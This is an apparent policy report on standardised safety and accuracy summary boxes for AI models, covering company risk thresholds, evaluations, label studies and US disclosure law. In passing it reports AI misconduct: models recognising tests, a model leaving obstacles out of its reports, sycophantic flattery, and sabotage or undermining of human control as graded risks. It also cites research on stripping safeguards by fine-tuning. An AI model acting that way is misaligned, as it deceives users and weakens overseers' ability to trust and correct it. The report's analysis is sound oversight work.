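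Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical" levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and "tracked" levels for lesser but still significant harm. Anthropic describes each threshold in words instead of using grades.

| Area | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Critical: helps attackers enough to add severe harm | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
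| Biological and chemical weapons | One threshold for helping people with basic training make known kinds of weapon, another for replacing the rare experts needed for new kinds | Tracked or critical, depending on how much harm groups with low to medium resources could do with its help | High: helps people with basic training make known weapons. Critical: helps experts develop new ones |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Critical: has substantially sped up AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant |
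| The model's own conduct | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Tracked: could significantly undermine human control | No grade, though OpenAI is studying related risks |

For cyberattacks, "critical" is a lower bar at Google than at OpenAI. A model can reach Google's level by helping human attackers, but OpenAI's requires it to work largely on its own. The same model could therefore be "critical" under Google's policy and only "High" under OpenAI's. An Anthropic model would have no cyber grade, even if it were capable of cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was the first model to complete AISI's earlier cyber range.

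The AI research thresholds differ even more. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High in this area, which is comparable to giving every researcher an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is much higher because it requires a model that could replace all of them, so readers can't tell from the High rating whether GPT-6.2 Astra would meet it. The biological thresholds are the most similar. All three companies ask whether a model would help people without much expertise or money cause mass harm, so an agency that wanted a common definition could start there.

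A summary box would then need a standard for which evidence counts. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google's policy for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

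The meanings of the companies' grades also change over time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy tied each level of ability to required protections, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own policy in August 2026. A box that used these grades would need to give the policy version, and even then "High" ratings from different years might not be comparable.

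### Why a test shows only a minimum

A test of ability gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails to break into a network under test conditions may still be able to with better tools, more computing power or clearer instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on the AISI range means that it did not succeed in that setup, and a box that reported this as "cannot attack networks" would be wrong.

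Google says in its framework that other people may put much more effort into elicitation, or drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, than the company does in its tests. It therefore wants its tests to err on the side of caution. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared company policies and found 12 that covered accountability but only seven that covered elicitation.

This gives developers the opposite incentive from ordinary benchmarks. A company that wants a low score for weapons knowledge can put little effort into testing. As a result, an honest developer that tests thoroughly could look more dangerous than a careless one. Any row on dangerous ability would need to include how much effort the tester made, or an agency would have to set a minimum.

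A result may also be unrepresentative if the model recognises the test.

The lower bound applies to ability, not to harm. A company with an alert security team might have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra early on, so real attacks could succeed less often than the 12 out of 12 in the test. Like an outgrown benchmark, AISI's range also could not measure further improvement, so an agency would have to update the row.

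### Common grades and reporting standards

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, has tried to create a common safety grade for chatbots. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests chatbots with prompts in 12 areas of harm, including violent crime, self-harm, hate speech and weapons of mass destruction. An automated judge counts the unacceptable answers, and the chatbot gets one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret.

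Most of the grades are relative to a reference system built from smaller, openly available models. A chatbot is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, chatbots that fail on 1.1% and 2.9% would both be "Good", although the second fails more than twice as often. "Excellent" requires a failure rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference's rate.

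AILuminate comes closer to a summary box than anything the developers publish, because one organisation runs it using one method and one scale. But it measures how a chatbot answers harmful prompts, not what it could do with its safeguards off. A model with no knowledge of viruses could get the same grade as one with a lot of knowledge that always refuses harmful requests. The grade is reasonable for a company choosing a customer service chatbot, but it would be of little use to an official who wants to know what would happen if someone stole the model.

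STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what developers should report about their tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but it does not award grades. Developers should explain how the test relates to a real threat, which version of the model they tested and with which safeguards, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, how human experts did on the same questions, and how the result affected their conclusion about the risk.

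These details would let an expert judge whether a score of 61% on a virology test means much. STREAM also comes with a template for developers to fill in. The template is three pages long and covers only one area of danger, so the full details would not fit in a one-page box, but the box could link to them.

Outside testers are starting to follow standards too. SecureBio checked its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. A row could include a note that a test met STREAM or AEF-1. Like the "tested to" mark on an electrical appliance, the note could reassure readers who don't know what it means. That reassurance could be misplaced, because a test that meets every reporting rule can still show that a model is dangerous.

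Sherman and Eisenberg, who work at Credo AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, proposed a broader template in *AI Risk Profiles* (2023). Its nine headings include misuse, security, privacy, bias and long-term risk, and each profile describes the risks and what the developer has done about them. The profiles are short and readable, and a buyer could go through two side by side. But the template standardises only the headings, as the bills in Congress would. The entries are descriptions, not measurements, so the reader still has to work out how the risks compare, which is the difficult part.

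None of the three replaces the others. AILuminate could provide a row on everyday harmful answers, and STREAM could provide the supporting file for a row on weapons. The risk profile's headings might help business buyers who need an overview. An agency would still have to create a common measure of cyber ability.

### Would a danger row help attackers?

A public table of cyberattack skills would show criminals which model to use. This might save less skilled attackers some time, but skilled attackers would probably gain little, because they can try the public models themselves and developers already announce much of this information. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them.

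An attacker may find the row on safeguards more useful than the row on ability. If two models were equally capable, they would choose the one that refuses 59% of jailbreak attempts over the one that refuses 91.5%. But the same comparison would put pressure on the developer with the weaker safeguards, and companies considering building on that model would learn of the weakness.

Defenders can also use the information. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the AISI result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. Organisations would have had less reason to do so if the institute had told only OpenAI.

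The case for secrecy is stronger for biology than for software, because a company can fix a software flaw within days, but nobody can fix a weakness in the human body that quickly. Publishing which questions a model answered well could help someone who wanted to make a weapon, so a public row should give only an overall result.

For both areas, it seems sensible to publish what the model achieved and under what conditions, but keep the methods confidential. Anthropic already redacts its public risk reports for reasons including public safety, trade secrets and privacy. It promises to disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly. Google aims to share test details with governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with.

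SecureBio told OpenAI about the missing refusals on 30 October, OpenAI supplied a corrected version on 6 November, and SecureBio published its report on 2 December. A rule for the box could similarly give developers a short period to fix a weakness before the figure appears, provided they do not release the model in the meantime.

### The safety rows filled in

The table below again includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, but replaces Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5.5, which SecureBio included in its virology chart. "No figure" again means only that the results discussed above don't include one.

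| Row | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cyber grade | Critical | Anthropic has no cyber threshold | No figure |
| Practice network taken over, safeguards off | 12 of 12 runs | No figure | No figure |
| Developer's grade for biological and chemical weapons | High | No figure | No figure |
| Virology questions right, refusals left out | About 61% | About the same | No figure |
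| Developer's grade for AI research | High | Not comparable (different thresholds) | Not comparable (different thresholds) |
| Jailbreak attempts refused, cyber | Not comparable (91.5% is for GPT-6 Astra) | No figure | No figure |
| Requests to evade DNA checks refused, full safeguards | 100% | No figure | No figure |
| Conduct | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles | Not comparable (different tests) | Not comparable (different tests) |

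Only the virology row allows a comparison between two companies, and their models score about the same. Those figures also leave out the models' refusals, so a buyer cannot use them to judge which of the two is safer to use. GPT-6.2 Astra looks like the most dangerous model in the table mainly because it has the most entries. A reader who mistook an empty cell for a good result would favor the models that had not been publicly tested.

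Some of the gaps should be fairly easy to fill. AISI expects to test other companies' models, and SecureBio already gives the same biology questions to models from several developers. The refusal rows would need a shared, secret set of jailbreaks, which testers would have to replace as developers learned to block them. The conduct row would probably take longest, because testers would first have to agree which situations to stage and which bad behaviour matters most.

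## How users respond to labels on AI and other digital products

Even a complete safety table would help only if people used it. Experiments suggest that AI labels readily change people's opinions of a product, but there is much less evidence that they change what people do. None of these experiments had people choose between real chatbots with and without a summary box, so each tests only part of what a box would have to do.

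### A warning on a flattering chatbot

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, a chatbot may tell a user who was at fault in a quarrel with a friend that they did nothing wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning would make people less susceptible to this. Their results cover 2,610 people, who each discussed a real dispute of their own in a short chat with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

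All four groups talked to the same chatbot. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group's banner added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how likely they were to use it again. They also rated how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The table compares each of the two stronger warnings with having no banner, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The researchers treated 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. If answers followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would put about 56% of the warned group below the average for the group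 without a banner.

| What people rated | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its answers | No significant effect | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Their own behaviour as right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
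| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the last two rows could be due to chance, while the other numbers are statistically significant. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measure, although Ibrahim and colleagues note that recent legislative proposals focus on this kind of notice.

The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. The harsher warning reduced people's belief that they were right (−0.09, with a margin of error extending to −0.20) almost as much as it reduced their trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11). So the warnings may have made people slightly less sure they were right. The evidence on repairing the conflict is clearer, because the harsher warning is unlikely to have produced an improvement of more than about 0.09.

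People felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them, which may be why the flattery still worked. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may think a general warning applies only to others.

An AI box with a row on flattery would probably have the same weakness if people read it and kept using the same chatbot. But a box is mainly meant to help people choose, and these participants had no other chatbot to switch to. The most relevant result is therefore that participants said they were less likely to use the chatbot again, although this was only a stated intention. Other research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite found that users tend to prefer flattering chatbots to ones that push back, so some people might even choose a model because of a bad figure in that row. Training models to flatter less would also protect people who never read the box.

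### Shorter privacy notices

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) describes a study of web browsing by more than 90,000 American households. Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. Simplifying a document might therefore help only the people who see it.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested simplified privacy notices with an online survey on risky sexual behaviour. The survey was fake, but participants were told it would help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. Before the sensitive questions, each person saw one of six versions of a privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. All six had the same terms, but only some followed recommended practices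 such as clear headings and concrete examples.

The terms were deliberately bad, allowing the organisers to sell people's answers and give them to insurance companies. Yet the simpler versions had little or no effect on whether people understood the notice, what they revealed about themselves or what rights they thought they had. People who saw the policy were satisfied with it, but so were those who saw only a blank screen. Ben-Shahar (2017) told Congress in *The Failure of Transparency* that even a short warning box modelled on the Nutrition Facts panel made no difference.

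This is the closest test of whether a box format alone changes what people do online. Ben-Shahar had already argued against mandated disclosure, so the two researchers circulated a draft of their paper before collecting data, to make it harder to accuse them of adjusting the analysis to fit their views. The result is evidence against the idea that people ignore notices mainly because they are badly written. It is less informative about shopping, because participants could not compare two surveys and choose the one with better terms.

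People may also rely on what they already believe about a company. In another experiment that the law school describes, 1,441 people read excerpts from Facebook's or Google's privacy policies. Some explained the companies' practices clearly, while others were so vague that they arguably didn't give the companies permission for those practices. Participants seemed to read closely, but the wording had no measurable effect on their views. Many thought they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even if they had read the vague version.

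### Labels that vouch for a product

With a certification label, an auditor judges the details so that readers don't have to. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about an existing label, the Digital Trust Label. To get the label, a digital service must pass an audit of 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

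Each participant chose an everyday use of AI, such as route planning, and one with more at stake, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval. They rated their trust in both from 0 to 100, then again after learning that the AI had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the everyday ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 points for the high-stakes uses and about 5 for the everyday ones.

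Because the same people gave both ratings, some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. In an AI summary box, the tester's name could therefore matter as much as the score.

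Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, and some pointed out that the label did not cover how often the AI was right. Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers intended, compared with 11 for "security". A row on fairness or safety in an AI box would need a more specific name.

More trust is also not always good. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of an academic experiment with 644 people, reports that certification initially made participants trust an AI system more and watch it less carefully. Both effects faded after participants had used the system. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that a good rating is most likely to mislead people before they have used a product.

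Labels with several levels can lower trust as well as raise it. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed fictional smart fridges and voice assistants to 100 people. Some of the products had a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness as low, medium or high. The higher a product's rating, the more people trusted it, the more they intended to use it and the more they thought it was worth.

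Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium rating, so they did not assume the worst when information was missing. A developer with a bad result would therefore do better to leave the row blank, which is a good reason to make an AI box compulsory.

### How people end up with a model

Most of these labels are designed for people comparing products, but many people never compare chatbots. Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 American users between August and October 2025 for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026). When asked what had influenced their choice of tool, 14 mentioned its popularity, 12 mentioned how well it suited their needs and seven mentioned its price.

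Ten of the 14 also took popularity as a sign that a tool was secure. One reasoned that ChatGPT was so big that any problem would affect everybody else too. Seven people brought up security or privacy without prompting. Ten said they could not find usable information about security or privacy when they were choosing a tool. Fifteen had looked at official documents, mostly by skimming them, and two of those had an AI tool summarise the documents. Six people consulted online communities or articles. The sample is too small to estimate how common any of this is.

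Eight people doubted the official information, and four wanted independent audits. One of them imagined a website comparing companies in a chart. A comparison site could do something close to this with standard boxes.

Other people barely choose an assistant. One may come with their phone, or their employer may provide one and ban the rest. Even people who do choose have little reason to compare free chatbots carefully, because they can try one.

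People who try a chatbot can tell whether they like its style, but not necessarily whether its answers are right. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes*, a 2026 paper on a simulated market for AI products, notes that users often cannot verify quality before or after use. Its results suggest that even partial disclosure can help people make better decisions, so a summary box might be useful even if it doesn't cover everything.

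The model can also change after someone has chosen a product. A chatbot may send easy questions to a cheaper model, or move free users to a smaller one when they reach a limit. Developers also replace old versions. The box someone read when they signed up could therefore describe a model they no longer use. If a product switches between several models, the box would have to give figures for each model or for the product as a whole.

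### When a box could still affect a choice

As the savings trials suggest, the best time to show individuals the box is probably when they are already making a decision, such as whether to pay for a subscription. The box could still warn someone downloading a free app about a serious weakness, but they may prefer to judge the app by trying it.

Cao and colleagues also asked people to sketch how they wanted to receive security and privacy information. Participants generally wanted a brief summary before they started using a tool, and more detail and control afterwards. That preference fits layered disclosure, with the short box at sign-up and the longer document in the settings.

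The product could also show users an update when its model changes, listing only the rows that are different, such as "Wrong answers per 1,000 questions: 50 before, 90 now". This would be quicker to read than a whole new box and would give users a reason to reconsider a choice they had made months earlier. But it would only help if they could keep the old model or switch to another product.

A box could also appear during use, for example when someone asks about a drug dose. By then, the person probably wants an answer more than a new chatbot, so the box would serve mainly as a warning to check the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues kept banners on the screen throughout the conversation, but the banners did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. One of Cao and colleagues' interviewees wanted a warning every time the app opened, like the screen in some cars that drivers dismiss by pressing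 OK. But people who see the same notice every day soon start dismissing it without reading it.

When a phone maker or an employer chooses the default AI, it should see the summary box before signing the contract, because it can negotiate or pick another supplier and the people who use that AI may not be able to.

### Business buyers

A company buying an AI service usually has a deadline for deciding and someone whose job is to compare the options. One of Cao and colleagues' interviewees said a law firm would compare the privacy of different tools because a leak of its litigation strategy could be damaging.

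There is some evidence that a short format helps people with this kind of task. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a card that gives an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, steps taken to address those risks, and some technical details. They asked 235 people to write emails for or against two invented supermarket systems, a face-recognition checkout and a licence plate reader. Each person wrote one email using the card and one using a longer report on the same topics.

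| Group | Email quality out of 5, card / report | Average time, card / report | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 3.53 / 2.17 | 6 min 5 s / 7 min 40 s | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 3.59 / 2.31 | 7 min 24 s / 9 min 55 s | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 2.92 / 1.91 | 5 min 26 s / 6 min 34 s | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. The two professional groups improved by about 1.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the public, so a short format can help professionals as well as beginners. But some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

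Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which ones were written with the card. They gave higher marks to emails that discussed risks and precautions. The card set these out clearly, so it may have helped people meet the grading criteria more than it improved their judgement. The systems were invented, so the experiment had no right answer, and nobody had to choose between two suppliers.

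Only one of these studies measured what people did with real AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, about 43% of its 74,970 models had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This does not show that the cards attracted users, because developers may be more likely to write cards for models that are already popular.

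The researchers therefore added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 47%. Among the other 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the batch of 26. This explanation is unconvincing because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and tracked each for three weeks, so the holiday fell within both periods. With so few models, the difference between the batches could easily be due to chance.

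The model cards in the experiment averaged almost 600 words, and a Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes to write each one. If the cards did increase downloads, it may have been because they explained how to use the model. The experiment did not test whether technical readers avoid a model when its card contains bad results.

Many model cards contained no evaluation results. Of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues analysed, 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, fewer than half had an evaluation section.

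## Keeping an AI box accurate and lawful

A law could require developers to report the evaluation results that most Hugging Face model cards lack, but someone would still have to check the entries. They could be wrong or misleading because a developer made a mistake or picked flattering results. They could also stop being accurate if the model changes after release or a company that builds a product on it alters its behavior. In the United States, the law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. Recent rulings suggest that courts would probably uphold a requirement to report a count of wrong answers, but might not uphold a requirement to predict catastrophe.

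### Labels that sellers fill in themselves

Since December 2020, Apple has required App Store developers to fill in a privacy label listing the kinds of data their app collects. Apple does not verify each label before it appears. In January 2021, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler checked about two dozen apps and found more than a dozen labels that were misleading or false.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) reported a larger check of 1,759 apps. Among apps labeled as collecting no data, about 80% contained code from a tracking company, and 69% contacted a known tracking company when first opened. Some of these labels may still have been accurate, because Apple's rules exempt some uses of data, but people who relied on them to choose an app would often have been misled.

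Some of the errors in Apple's privacy labels are probably honest mistakes. Li and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone app developers for *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022). Some misread Apple's definitions or did not know what data the third-party code in their app was collecting. There seems to be less evidence on the accuracy of US broadband labels, which internet providers have had to display since 2024. Broadband customers can at least compare the price on the label with their bill and run a free speed test, whereas chatbot users have no similar way to check an error rate.

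A large AI company can also be wrong about its own product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company also revised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

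An outside tester using the ordinary public version would have found the filters working. An auditor has to inspect the company's internal systems to catch such a gap, which costs more than running a test and requires the company's cooperation or a legal right of entry. A cheaper addition is to require the developer to correct the box, and mark the correction, as soon as it discovers an error.

### What METR could and could not check

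An entry can be literally defensible and still give the wrong impression. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put AI's speedup of the company's research at less than a factor of two, and a doubling is one of Anthropic's thresholds.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put Anthropic's central estimate of the overall speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private figures, calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

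In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. A box with a row for "threshold crossed: no" would have been misleading in the same way, since 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold. A number with its range of uncertainty would be harder to distort.

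METR also made its own estimate, concluding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate measures something slightly different, because METR attributed only about 80% of the increase to AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

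Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and mark where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He wants Congress to demand the full version.

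The work was also expensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly

2.5 × 11 ≈ 28 weeks of one person's work,

for one question at one company. METR took no payment, which protects its independence but is hard to repeat for every developer and every release. If the developer paid, the tester would have a reason to please it. An agency could instead collect a fee from all developers and choose the testers itself. The cost would be much lower for rows that only need a fixed test, like the count of right and wrong answers.

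"Reviewed by METR" can mean quite different things. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the same risk report, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic did not veto publication or make redactions, but a reader of a one-line entry would want to know that it could have vetoed publication. The row on outside testing should therefore include what the tester saw, whether the developer could block the result, and who paid.

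Outside review can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion on automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### When the model changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A box showing a flattery score from before the update would have been wrong while the update was live, even though the product's name had not changed.

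The same thing can happen to a test score. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when told to. It had not necessarily lost the underlying ability, but someone using it the same way as before still got worse answers.

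The easiest remedy is to put a dated version number on the box. Business customers can often request a dated version and keep using it for a while, so they can match the version to its test results. People who use a chatbot app usually get whatever version the company is running that day, so the app would have to display the version and link it to the right box.

Card issuers must generally give customers 45 days' notice before a significant change in terms. Some advance notice would help companies that have built software on a model, because they could test the new version before switching to it. But 45 days would be too long to wait for a safety fix, such as one that stops a model from helping people evade DNA checks. For urgent fixes, notice on the day of the change would be more sensible.

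The harder problem is deciding which changes should require new tests. Rerunning every test after every small update would be slow, and a developer might put off useful fixes to avoid it. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, which leaves the developer to judge what is substantial. An agency could add a numerical threshold. For example, the developer might run a short sample of the tests after each update and repeat the full set if any result moved by more than the test's normal variation. Regular retests by an outsider would catch gradual changes that never reach the threshold.

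### When another company builds on the model

A bank's chatbot may run on a well-known model but have different instructions, documents and filters. These can make the chatbot safer than the original model, for instance by making it refuse anything unrelated to banking, or less safe. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on only 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on harmless data also weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a company could weaken them by accident.

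H.R. 8094 would require a link to the original developer's page. The link would cost almost nothing, but readers could credit the product with a score it would no longer earn. The product's own box should therefore label the copied figures as the original model's. A company that had only added a logo and some instructions could rerun a few of the tests, while one that had retrained the model would need to repeat the safety tests too. That would be a real burden for a small firm, but the original developer or a public body could reduce it by supplying the tests in a form others could run.

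### Penalties for a false entry

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about whether it follows its own safety framework. Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million.

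A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt. The exemption protects a developer whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong, which is fair given how uncertain the tests are, but it would also make a case about "less than a factor of two" difficult to win. The prohibition does not cover a false hallucination rate unless the rate bears on catastrophic risk, so ordinary consumer protection law would have to cover it.

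For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the state detected one false statement in ten, the expected penalty would be at most

10% × $1 million = $100,000.

The one-in-ten rate is invented, but it shows why checking matters as much as the size of the fine. A developer might worry more about bad publicity and losing business customers than about the fine.

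H.R. 8094 would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can already act against a company that deceives its customers, even in a voluntary document, but it usually cannot fine the company for a first offence. A court can, however, impose a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation if a company breaks an FTC rule and knew or should have known that it was doing so. Each day of a continuing violation can count separately, so one false entry left up for 30 days could cost $1.5 million at $50,000 a day.

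A daily fine gives developers a good reason to correct errors quickly, but it may also encourage them to write vague or heavily qualified entries. Fixed rows and units limit this, because a developer cannot easily hedge a figure like "236 wrong out of 1,000".

### How American courts treat compulsory statements

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. A developer could therefore challenge the box as compelled speech. Much depends on which of three tests a court applies:

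- **The lighter test** comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. A state can require sellers to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they offer if this reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** is the usual test for other rules on commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the rule has to advance it directly without going much further than necessary.
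- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most other compelled speech. The state needs a compelling interest and a rule narrowly designed to serve it, so it usually loses.

The Schumer box easily passes the lighter test because the bank is disclosing its own prices. An AI box would be harder to defend wherever it required a company to give an opinion. Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show where that difficulty begins.

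*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give the state their opinion on which content might harm children and pressured them to restrict that content. California argued that the reports would be confidential, but the court found that the First Amendment still applied. Moving a difficult row of an AI box into a confidential file would therefore not automatically make it constitutional.

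In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked the part of a California law that required large social media platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such content. The judges saw this as forcing companies to take positions on politically charged questions, and applied strict scrutiny. But they suggested that California might require platforms to disclose whether they moderated certain categories, without making them define those categories. By analogy, a row on whether a developer tests for political bias would be legally safer than one that required it to define bias.

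### The 2026 rulings

On 9 November 2026, a divided panel of the same court ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges separated three kinds of information.

A law can probably require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these reports as commercial speech because they are factual and useful to investors, and compared them to product warnings. It applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the lighter test could apply. The judges also relied on studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, so evidence that a disclosure works can help defend it in court. So far there is little such evidence for an AI box.

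The court treated emissions by a company's suppliers and customers differently. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that companies would have had to collect these figures from others or estimate them from industry averages. The court found neither method accurate enough to justify requiring the figures under strict scrutiny. It also rejected the second law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk, because companies would have to predict future events and make value judgements on a politically contested subject.

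The ruling is preliminary, and the state may still win at trial or on further appeal. A lower court also has to decide whether the valid part of the emissions law can stand without the invalid part. If it can't, one invalid requirement could void the valid ones too. Legislators could reduce that risk for an AI box by stating that if a court strikes out one row, the others remain in force.

The closest case on AI concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* lists among xAI's objections that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation. Supporters reply that the lighter test should apply because the summaries are facts about a commercial product and commercial speech is not limited to advertisements.

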